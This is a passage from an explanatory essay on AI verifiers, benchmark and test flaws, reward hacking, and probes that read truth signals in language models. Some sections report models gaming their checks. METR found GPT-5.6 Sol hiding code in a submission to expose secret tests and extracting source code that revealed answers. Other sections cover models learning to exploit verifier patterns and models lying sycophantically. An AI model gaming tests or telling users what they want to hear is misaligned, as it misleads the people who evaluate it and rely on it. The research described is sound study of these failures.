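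The Chinese company DeepSeek used simpler verifiers. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero through reinforcement learning with GRPO, without the usual earlier stage of imitating worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the two kinds of rules that determined the rewards. Some compared final answers with known ones or ran the model's code, while others checked whether its reasoning followed the required format.

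R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its texts were hard to read and mixed languages. A correct final number earned the full accuracy reward whatever language the reasoning was in. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the developers first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then rewarded it for keeping to one language as well as for accuracy and format. Next they had it write many answers, kept the best, added material on other subjects and trained it on these 800,000 or so examples. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and less harmful. No fixed rule can check helpfulness, so some of the rewards in this round came from a neural network trained to predict human preferences.

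### Proofs in 2026

Several later systems that write proofs in Lean have solved all or nearly all the problems in such contests. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists one that solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for American undergraduates, and two that solved all 12. Some have also produced Lean proofs for open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

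Checking research written in ordinary prose is much harder. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten problems that specialists had drawn from their own research. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, this time with Lean proofs of them all. Quartz (2026) noted that these proofs contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts, which its staff had helped to prepare.

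On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

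The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof, which make up half or more of the total. Alex Townsend of Cornell said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Without a Lean proof, readers have to rely on human referees or other language models, and both sometimes accept wrong arguments.

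### Why a good check can let many errors through

Suppose 5% of a model's answers to some hard questions are correct, and a verifier accepts 99% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the verifier accepts 495 of the 500 correct ones and 190 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so about 28% of the 685 accepted answers are wrong.

In general, let c be the share of answers that are correct, and let a and b be the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. Then

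share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − c)b / (ca + (1 − c)b).

If half the answers are correct, only about 2% of the answers the same verifier accepts are wrong. A developer who tested it on easy questions would think it nearly perfect and might then use it on open problems, where correct answers are rare.

Checking twice helps if the two checks fail independently. A second verifier with the same rates would cut the share of wrong answers from 28% to under 1%. But verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models used together as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

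The rates also depend on which model writes the answers. One language model, used as a verifier without a known solution, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, so b can rise as the model improves.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Answer checkers in mathematics more often reject correct answers than accept wrong ones. A program that compares text may count "0.5" as wrong because the stored solution is "1/2". One audit tested four configurations of common checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the solution, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Other researchers reviewed 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct.

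Tests of computer programs can fail in the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults in public software, each with tests to check whether a repair works. OpenAI compiled it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the problems, which its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. OpenAI concluded that at least that many had tests that reject correct repairs.

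The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required a specific detail of the original fix. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of software so that it uses the type labels in the code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a good fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description had left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a function for finding roots, but the tests also covered two others.

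OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and the unaudited problems may also have faults.

A model could still pass some of these tests if it had seen the original repair in training. OpenAI found signs of this in every leading model it examined. GPT-5.2, for example, solved a task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. The task description doesn't specify it, but in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software, which helped its repair pass.

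OpenAI recommended a newer set called SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that set too.

### Tests that a model can cheat

A test can also accept a program that doesn't work. One attacker, allowed repeated attempts, passed the tests with a repair known to be wrong on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. AI systems have found such gaps without being asked, which makes their abilities hard to measure.

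The research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) began such an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model exposed information about the secret tests by hiding code in a trial submission. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

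METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then had no data, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

METR's results span a range because automatic tests can't determine whether the model did what the task asked for. To decide this, someone has to detect the cheating and interpret the task's rules. As with the Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, the rules a program can apply are narrower than what people meant by them.

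### Which errors spoil training

A verifier's mistakes matter more when a model trains on its verdicts, but random mistakes do surprisingly little damage. If the verifier wrongly accepts a fraction b of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction d of correct ones, correct answers earn on average

J = 1 − b − d

more than wrong ones. The verifier in the arithmetic above has b = 0.02 and d = 0.01, so J = 0.97. As long as J is positive, training favours correct answers, only more slowly. In one test, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers J to 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when every reward was right. Other models cope less well, and a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

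Mistakes that follow a pattern are far more harmful, because the model can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write "python", and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the model did not learn to write it.

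Developers sometimes use a second language model as the verifier, particularly when answers are open-ended, but these verifiers have similar weaknesses. Some accept a single colon as an answer. In one training run, 94.26% of a model's answers ended up as the words "Thought Process:", which the verifier accepted.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a verifier makes errors matters less than whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. Most of their evidence comes from Qwen models and from mathematics, so this conclusion may not hold as well for other models or subjects.

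### Random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so most of that improvement did not seem to depend on rewarding the right answers. But Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a newer contest.

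One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculations that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

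Shao and colleagues point instead to the training procedure, which limits how far a single update can change the model. They think this limit reinforces the model's existing habits, such as working through a problem in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It calculates that the limit's effect is too small to serve as a signal, and it reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family as well. It also argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's.

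*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the starting point matters. An OLMo model trained with random rewards on strings of meaningless symbols got sharply different scores depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper suggests that the prompt brings out a skill the model already has, and that some random updates then make the model use that skill more readily.

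The dispute remains open, but the experiments show that a higher score after RLVR isn't enough to conclude that a model learned anything from the verifier. To find out, researchers have to compare that score with the score after training on random rewards, and test the model on problems written after its training data ended.

### Sutton's principle

In all these cases, people had to notice that the verifier was wrong. Sutton (2001) wanted to automate this upkeep. He argued that if designers don't want to keep an AI's knowledge correct themselves, the AI has to do it, so it must be able to verify what it has learned or been told. A system working on its own can therefore maintain only the knowledge it can verify itself.

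He thought this much harder than it looks. "There is a book on the table" takes seven words to write down, but a robot that wants to verify it must be able to reach out, pick up the book and recognise how that looks and feels. Even a robot with good routines for recognising doorways may try to walk through a painted door. Unless it also checks whether it got through, it can't use the failure to improve, and a person has to correct it.

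Sutton's solution is to attach a test of success to each routine. For chairs, the robot tries to sit and measures how well that went. It can then use the results to improve its detector of "sittable" things without a person to label them. The test also gives "sittable" a definite meaning, much as the wiring gave the memory cell SKY-BLUE its meaning. However, a low wall would pass and a broken chair would fail, so the robot learns which things it can sit on, which only roughly matches which things are chairs.

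He contrasts this with Cyc, where people maintain the knowledge. RLVR falls between the two because the model's answers improve without anyone correcting them one by one, but people still write and repair the verifier. A model that answers users directly may also have no verifier to check its answers.

Some researchers have tried to remove people from the process by letting a model grade itself. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. This can work for a while, even when the most common answer is usually wrong. In one experiment it was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the most common one and so earned no reward. As training makes the answers more alike, more of the wrong answers match the most common one and are rewarded. In one long training run, the share of correct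 rewards fell from about 80% to 48% while the model's average reward kept rising.

An outside check largely prevents this. When researchers counted the majority answer only if a Lean proof supported it, three models did about as well as they did with known solutions. In one comparison across nine sets of problems, they averaged 35.40 with the Lean check and 35.56 with known solutions. A model's agreement with itself is therefore a poor verifier in Sutton's sense, because it doesn't check the answer against anything outside the model.

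Sutton's principle is about systems that work alone, and most people don't meet its standard. Someone who believes that Springfield is the capital of Illinois has probably never verified it, and relies on maps and teachers. An AI could also rely on other sources, but it would need a way to judge which ones to trust.

### Which uses of truth a verifier covers

A verifier can check answers to questions for which people can write down in advance what a right answer looks like, such as those about formal proofs, calculations, chess positions and fully specified programs. For these questions, it can also provide the track records that Yudkowsky's isolated AI needs to compare its methods and that an agent needs to judge its successor.

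Fixed rules can only partly check answers to open empirical questions. A program can compare yesterday's forecast with today's rainfall, so a weather model can learn from a long series of such checks. But whether a new drug causes harm after 20 years, or whether a bridge will stand for a century, depends on events that haven't happened. A program can check these claims now against a simulation or past cases, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation or the similarity between the past cases and the new one.

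Questions about particular past events usually have no verifier. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript in its October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not how the proof was produced. To learn that, people need records and witnesses, and have to decide which of them to believe.

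Evaluative questions cause a different difficulty, because people disagree about the standard. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a Lean proof, and that proof doesn't establish whether the result is interesting or new.

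Developers try to extend RLVR to such questions with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade an answer. For medical advice, a rubric might give points for recommending a doctor's visit. In one study, a weak judge gave credit for 10.3% of the medical criteria that an answer had not met. A stronger judge reduced this kind of error, but other judges comparing the answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The remaining fault was in the rubric, which rewarded things that did not improve the answers.

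## How language models represent truth

Many questions have no verifier, but a language model may still have learned something about whether answers to them are true. Using probes on models' activations, researchers have found signals that separate true statements from false ones. These signals are strong for simple facts but weaker when the model has to calculate. Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly fail when a model changes its answer to please a user.

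Experimenters can infer what people believe from the choices they make. For example, someone who chooses a dollar if it rains over a dollar if it snows thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can see every activation in the model, change any of them and run the model again, which nobody can do with a brain.

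### Training and testing a probe

A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. They read these numbers at the full stop that ends each statement. Information in such a model flows only forwards through the text, so the last position can draw on the whole sentence. They then trained a probe as follows:

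1. Collect statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and label each one.
2. Run the model on each statement, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the average over all the statements. Call the result h.
3. Adjust a list of weights w until p = σ(w · h) is as close as possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones.
4. Apply w to the 30% of statements kept out of training.

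Here w · h means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per token. If w is (2, −1) and a statement's activations h are (0.5, −1), then w · h is 1 + 1 = 2, and p is σ(2), or about 0.88. Training adjusts w, the truth direction, but not the language model.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

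### Why success on new topics matters more

A high score on held-back statements about cities means that something in the activations separates the true statements from the false ones, but the property it tracks may not be truth. Researchers can train only on settled, unambiguous facts. Herrmann and Levinstein note that for such facts, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

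Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. Their data included statements like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences.

Poulis and colleagues found a more striking failure in probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. A feature like "this city and this country belong together" would produce this pattern, because it matches truth in the original statements and is the opposite of truth in the negated ones.

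Testing on new topics and new forms of sentence can expose the problem, which more statements of the same form would never have done. Even these tests can't rule out a feature that has coincided with truth in every test so far.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels are another limitation, because researchers can label only statements whose truth they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement X and its negation, with no label for which is true. Training reduces this loss:

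[p(X) − (1 − p(not X))]² + min(p(X), p(not X))².

The first part of the loss penalises incoherence, because it is zero only if the probabilities of X and not X add up to one. A probe could meet that condition by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second part penalises indecision by squaring the smaller probability. If p(X) = 0.9 and p(not X) = 0.2, the first part is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the second is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

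The method can use statements that nobody can check. For instance, no one knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but exactly one of "it does" and "it does not" is true.

Probes for features other than truth can also have a low loss. A probe that gives 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one has a loss of zero, so someone has to work out which end of the scale means "true". A more serious problem is that a probe for any feature that holds of exactly one statement in each pair also has a loss of zero. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally believes that the marble is in the basket and rejects the negation. A probe for "Sally believes this" would score perfectly on that pair, although the marble is in the box.

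Coherence narrows down what a probe might be tracking but leaves too many candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein give examples such as "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true in some other possible world", and report that Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made much the same argument. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier experiments, the method also gave unreliable results when they rephrased statements with negations.

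### Two directions to handle negation

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to labelled statements and found truth directions that carried over between topics and between sentence structures. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Their explanation uses two directions instead of one.

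Let t_A be the average activation for true affirmative statements minus the average for false ones, and let t_N be the same difference for negated statements. The general truth direction t_G lies along t_A + t_N, and the polarity direction t_P lies along t_A − t_N. For example, suppose t_A is (1, 2) and t_N is (1, −2). The sum is (2, 0), and the first number in the activations is higher on average for true statements of both kinds. The difference is (0, 4), and the second number is higher on average for true affirmative statements but lower for true negated ones. A probe along t_A puts most of its weight on the second number, so on average it scores false negated statements higher than true ones.

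In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested truth directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

The balance between the two directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. The two-direction account therefore seems to fit one stage of the model's processing, and later layers come closer to having a single direction for simple facts.

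### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Statements about cities are a narrow test. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of truth:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
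- Ethical: "I told the jury the correct information."

For each kind except the ethical one, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 statements, half true and half false, and removed poor ones by hand. The ethical set consists of 4,000 short examples from an existing collection. They mainly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and repeated the key experiments on smaller Llama and Qwen models.

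They also built two sets in which a model lies. For *sycophantic lying*, where a model tells users what they want to hear, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions without context. They then asked again, adding an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. The comparison cases had the same question and biography, but the model kept its answer.

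In *expectation-inverted lying*, true and false statements follow an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement goes against this instruction, so it counts as a lie, while a false statement counts as honest.

Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Those trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, and on some earlier tests in which models lie to reach a goal, for instance to hide insider trading. But they scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

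Neither set has labels for truth, so these failures should be interpreted carefully. The sycophantic labels depend on whether the model kept its original answer, which may have been wrong. In the expectation-inverted set, true statements count as lies, so a probe that followed literal truth perfectly would score 0. A score of 0.55 means the probes followed neither literal truth nor the user's expectation.

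A single probe trained on all the data did well on every set. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one topic fails to find it. But this probe has to rate a true statement as honest in most contexts and as a lie after the instruction to be dishonest, so it must track more than whether the statement is true. Something like "this is an honest answer in this context" better describes what it tracks.

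### Predicting where a probe will work

Researchers often compare two truth directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. This can mislead when activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In the data of Ying and colleagues, nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192. They therefore weighted the comparison by how much the test data vary:

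similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb)).

a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary together. Two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −24/26, or about −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if the first activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is 99.75/100.25, or about 0.995. The probes' weights differ only on the second activation, which barely varies, so the probes rank statements almost identically.

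Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, as measured by AUROC (R² = 0.98). With ordinary cosine similarity, R² was only 0.56.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores will also do well. Calculating the similarity also requires a probe trained on the second dataset, so it can't be used to predict success in a field without labels.

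### What later training changes

Developers first train a chat model to predict text, which produces a *base model*, and then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Ying and colleagues found that this second stage made models represent sycophancy less like the other kinds of truth. Probes trained on definitional, logical, empirical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

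They suggest that the shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The timing fits, but the experiment doesn't show that the shift causes sycophancy. Because of the shift, anyone who has tested a probe on a base model should test it again after further training.

In the same paper, Ying and colleagues looked for directions that work for only some kinds of truth. They trained a probe on all the data, removed the part of every activation along the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on the rest. Repeating this gave five directions that worked across all the datasets. The first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing these shared directions, they still found others that worked for one kind of data and were close to chance on the rest.

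In a separate experiment, Ying and colleagues erased the information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes. Some of the new probes worked on several other kinds of truth but failed completely on others. Directions with every degree of generality therefore coexist, forming the spectrum in the paper's title. This helps explain why earlier researchers reached opposite conclusions, since a probe trained on one topic can pick up any mixture of these directions. They recommend training probes on very varied data, but warn that the probes may still miss a new kind of deception.

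### Recalled facts and computed answers

A model can recall that Paris is in France, but it has to work out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. Poulis and colleagues used tasks of increasing difficulty to test whether truth directions still hold when a model has to work out an answer instead of recalling it. Their factual tasks began with single statements about cities, then moved to negations, pairs of facts, and finally counts, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Their arithmetic tasks used one, two or three operations, with false answers off by at most 10 so that they wouldn't be obvious. They tested two Llama models and two of Google's Gemma models, all with 9 billion weights or fewer.

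For recalled facts, probes became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. For arithmetic and for counts over longer lists, a usable signal appeared only in later layers. Counting over two cities behaved like recall, probably because the model can check both facts separately without counting. Performance began to fall with lists of three.

Probes also transferred badly to harder tasks. A probe trained on counts over two cities scored 0.57 on counts over five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model therefore had some information about the longer counts, but in a place where the first probe didn't detect it. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

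The wording around a statement also mattered. Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement made the truth directions for recalled facts almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Some probes transferred better with such questions. With them, a probe trained on sums with two operations averaged 0.96 on simple facts.

These models may still have a notion of truth for arithmetic despite the low scores. Poulis and colleagues didn't measure whether the models could do the sums, and a model that can't work out an answer has nothing to compare a statement with. The harder statements were also longer, and length alone might affect the probes. The researchers didn't test larger models or "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The results do show that a probe's success on recalled facts gives little assurance that it will work on a bridge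 calculation.

### How one direction varies with the material

In July 2026, Vicidomini, an independent researcher, published a preprint on 14 small models with fewer than 4 billion weights each. The method uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's removes most of what they share. A standard calculation then finds the direction along which these differences are largest. Someone has to know that exactly one sentence in each pair is true, but the calculation doesn't depend on which one it is. As with contrast-consistent search, the method needs labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true".

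The results depended on whether the test sentences ended with a full stop. Without one, the last token is the word that differs between sentences, so the activations contain that word's identity as well as any information about whether the sentence is true. This makes the truth signal look simpler than it is. Averaged over six models, a probe free to use all the activations beat the single direction by 0.094 with the full stop, but by only 0.016 without it.

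In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the single direction did well on 45 pairs of familiar facts but lost ground on other material:

| Data | Single direction (AUROC) | Full probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 familiar facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact, a collection that includes obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 |

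Vicidomini thinks that one direction represents truth when the model has learned the facts, and that truth spreads across several directions when it hasn't. The model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact statements correctly. Vicidomini also claims that, within each family of models, the gap between the two columns is narrower for models that have learned more facts. The preprint's figures don't fully support this. Two versions of Gemma 2 completed 36% and 34% of the facts correctly, with gaps of 0.098 and 0.007, so the version that completed slightly fewer had by far the smaller gap. The drop on mixed data is stronger evidence, and it suggests that different material needs different directions.

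However, these directions are arranged similarly in different models, including models that different companies trained separately. In each of 14 models, Vicidomini fitted a direction for each of 33 types of fact, such as people's mother tongues, the manufacturers of products and the continents that places belong to, then mapped which types had similar directions. All 91 comparisons between the models' maps showed positive agreement, with an average of 0.798 after correction for measurement noise, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

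All 33 types concern recalled facts. Vicidomini predicts that arithmetic will fit into the same arrangement with weaker agreement, but hasn't yet tested this.

### Choosing answers without a trained classifier

If activations contain information about truth, it might help a model to answer questions. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tried this with five models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Instead of training a probe, they took 50 multiple-choice questions and averaged a difference:

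d = average of [h(question, right answer) − average of h(question, wrong answers)].

To answer a new question, they ran the model once on each possible answer, calculated d · h, and chose the answer with the highest value. They compared this with the usual method of choosing the answer whose wording has the highest probability under the model.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options, the direction raised accuracy from 41.0% to 61.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 35.0% to 44.7% for the smallest Llama model. On TruthfulQA, a direction calculated from that dataset raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.7% to 80.4%. A logistic regression classifier trained on the same examples did about equally well.

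Subtracting the activations for wrong answers was essential. Gemma-2-2B scored 66.5% on ARC-Challenge with this approach and 44.4% with the usual method, but its score fell to 27.6% when Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the activations for a blank answer instead. The blank version mainly captured what happens when any answer, right or wrong, follows a question.

The gains probably overstate how much unused knowledge the models contain. The usual method penalises correct answers with unusual wording, and a model might choose better if given all the options together. On TruthfulQA, correct answers are often more cautious than the popular misconceptions listed with them, so the direction could partly track caution.

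The direction was also much less useful for judging one answer at a time. On ARC-Challenge, it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the wording. When the model wrote its own answers to general-knowledge questions, using the direction to choose among five attempts gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly worse than the 36.0% from taking the model's most probable answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five attempts included one would have given 46.7%.

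Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and a set of biology questions were nearly perpendicular in most of the models. They infer that models have separate notions of correctness for different tasks. They compared the directions using ordinary cosine similarity, which can make similar probes look unrelated, but their transfer results support the same conclusion. The ARC direction raised TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points in three small models, compared with about 38 to 45 points for a direction from TruthfulQA itself. It also made all three models worse at completing everyday stories plausibly.

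### When a signal counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the more fully a state meets them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right about questions on which the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speakers are right about whether it is raining, but doesn't expect them to be right about monetary policy. Models meet this condition well for recalled facts, where probes from suitable layers are nearly perfect. The poor results on long counts and sums aren't evidence against accuracy until someone shows that the same models can solve those problems.

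*Coherence* requires the state to respect logic and probability, and to give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also handle combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a direction learned from simple statements also works on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", which is an improvement on the probes of 2023.

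AUROC measures only how well a probe's scores rank true statements above false ones. If a probe gives 0.9 to every true statement and 0.4 to every false one, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation add up to 1.3 instead of 1. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the probabilities are coherent. The strong effect of adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement is another reason for caution, because the question doesn't change what would make the statement true.

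*Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the model's state to work on every subject. A direction that flips between subjects would fail, even if it worked on each one separately. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. The five kinds of truth that Ying and colleagues tested have a lot in common, but a direction found using science questions helps little on TruthfulQA. Probes that cover every domain need labelled examples from each, and the one that also handled expectation-inverted lying can't have been detecting literal truth.

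The fourth condition, *use*, is that the model relies on the state when it generates text. Some sceptics argue that language models cannot meet this condition in principle because they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and as a by-product people came to track the truth in some areas. A model might similarly track truth because doing so helps it predict text, but experiments are needed to determine whether it uses a particular state in this way.

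### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Activations contain many traces of the text a model has processed, and a probe can learn to read one that has no effect on the model's answers. Similarly, someone can often infer the prevailing wind from the pattern of rust on a bridge, although nothing in the bridge uses that information. For example, Armstrong and colleagues think that the models contain more information about correctness than their output reflects. If so, part of that information fails the condition of use, however well a probe can read it.

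An intervention experiment tests use directly by changing the state and observing what happens to the answers. Ying and colleagues did this with Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

They then added a truth direction to the model's activations at layer 15 and measured again. Domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the model slightly worse.

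These effects were small, and they were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Where it favoured the wrong answer, the intervention did almost nothing. The intervention mostly lowered the probability of the wrong answer without raising that of the correct one. This is some evidence that the model uses domain-specific directions, but intervening on them falls well short of reliably making the model give true answers.

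The general direction may have failed because it combines several narrower directions, and the model uses only those. In that case, a probe could still use the general direction to monitor the model, but changing it would not reliably change the answers. The test may also have been too limited, since all the questions were factual and the general direction includes information about sycophancy.

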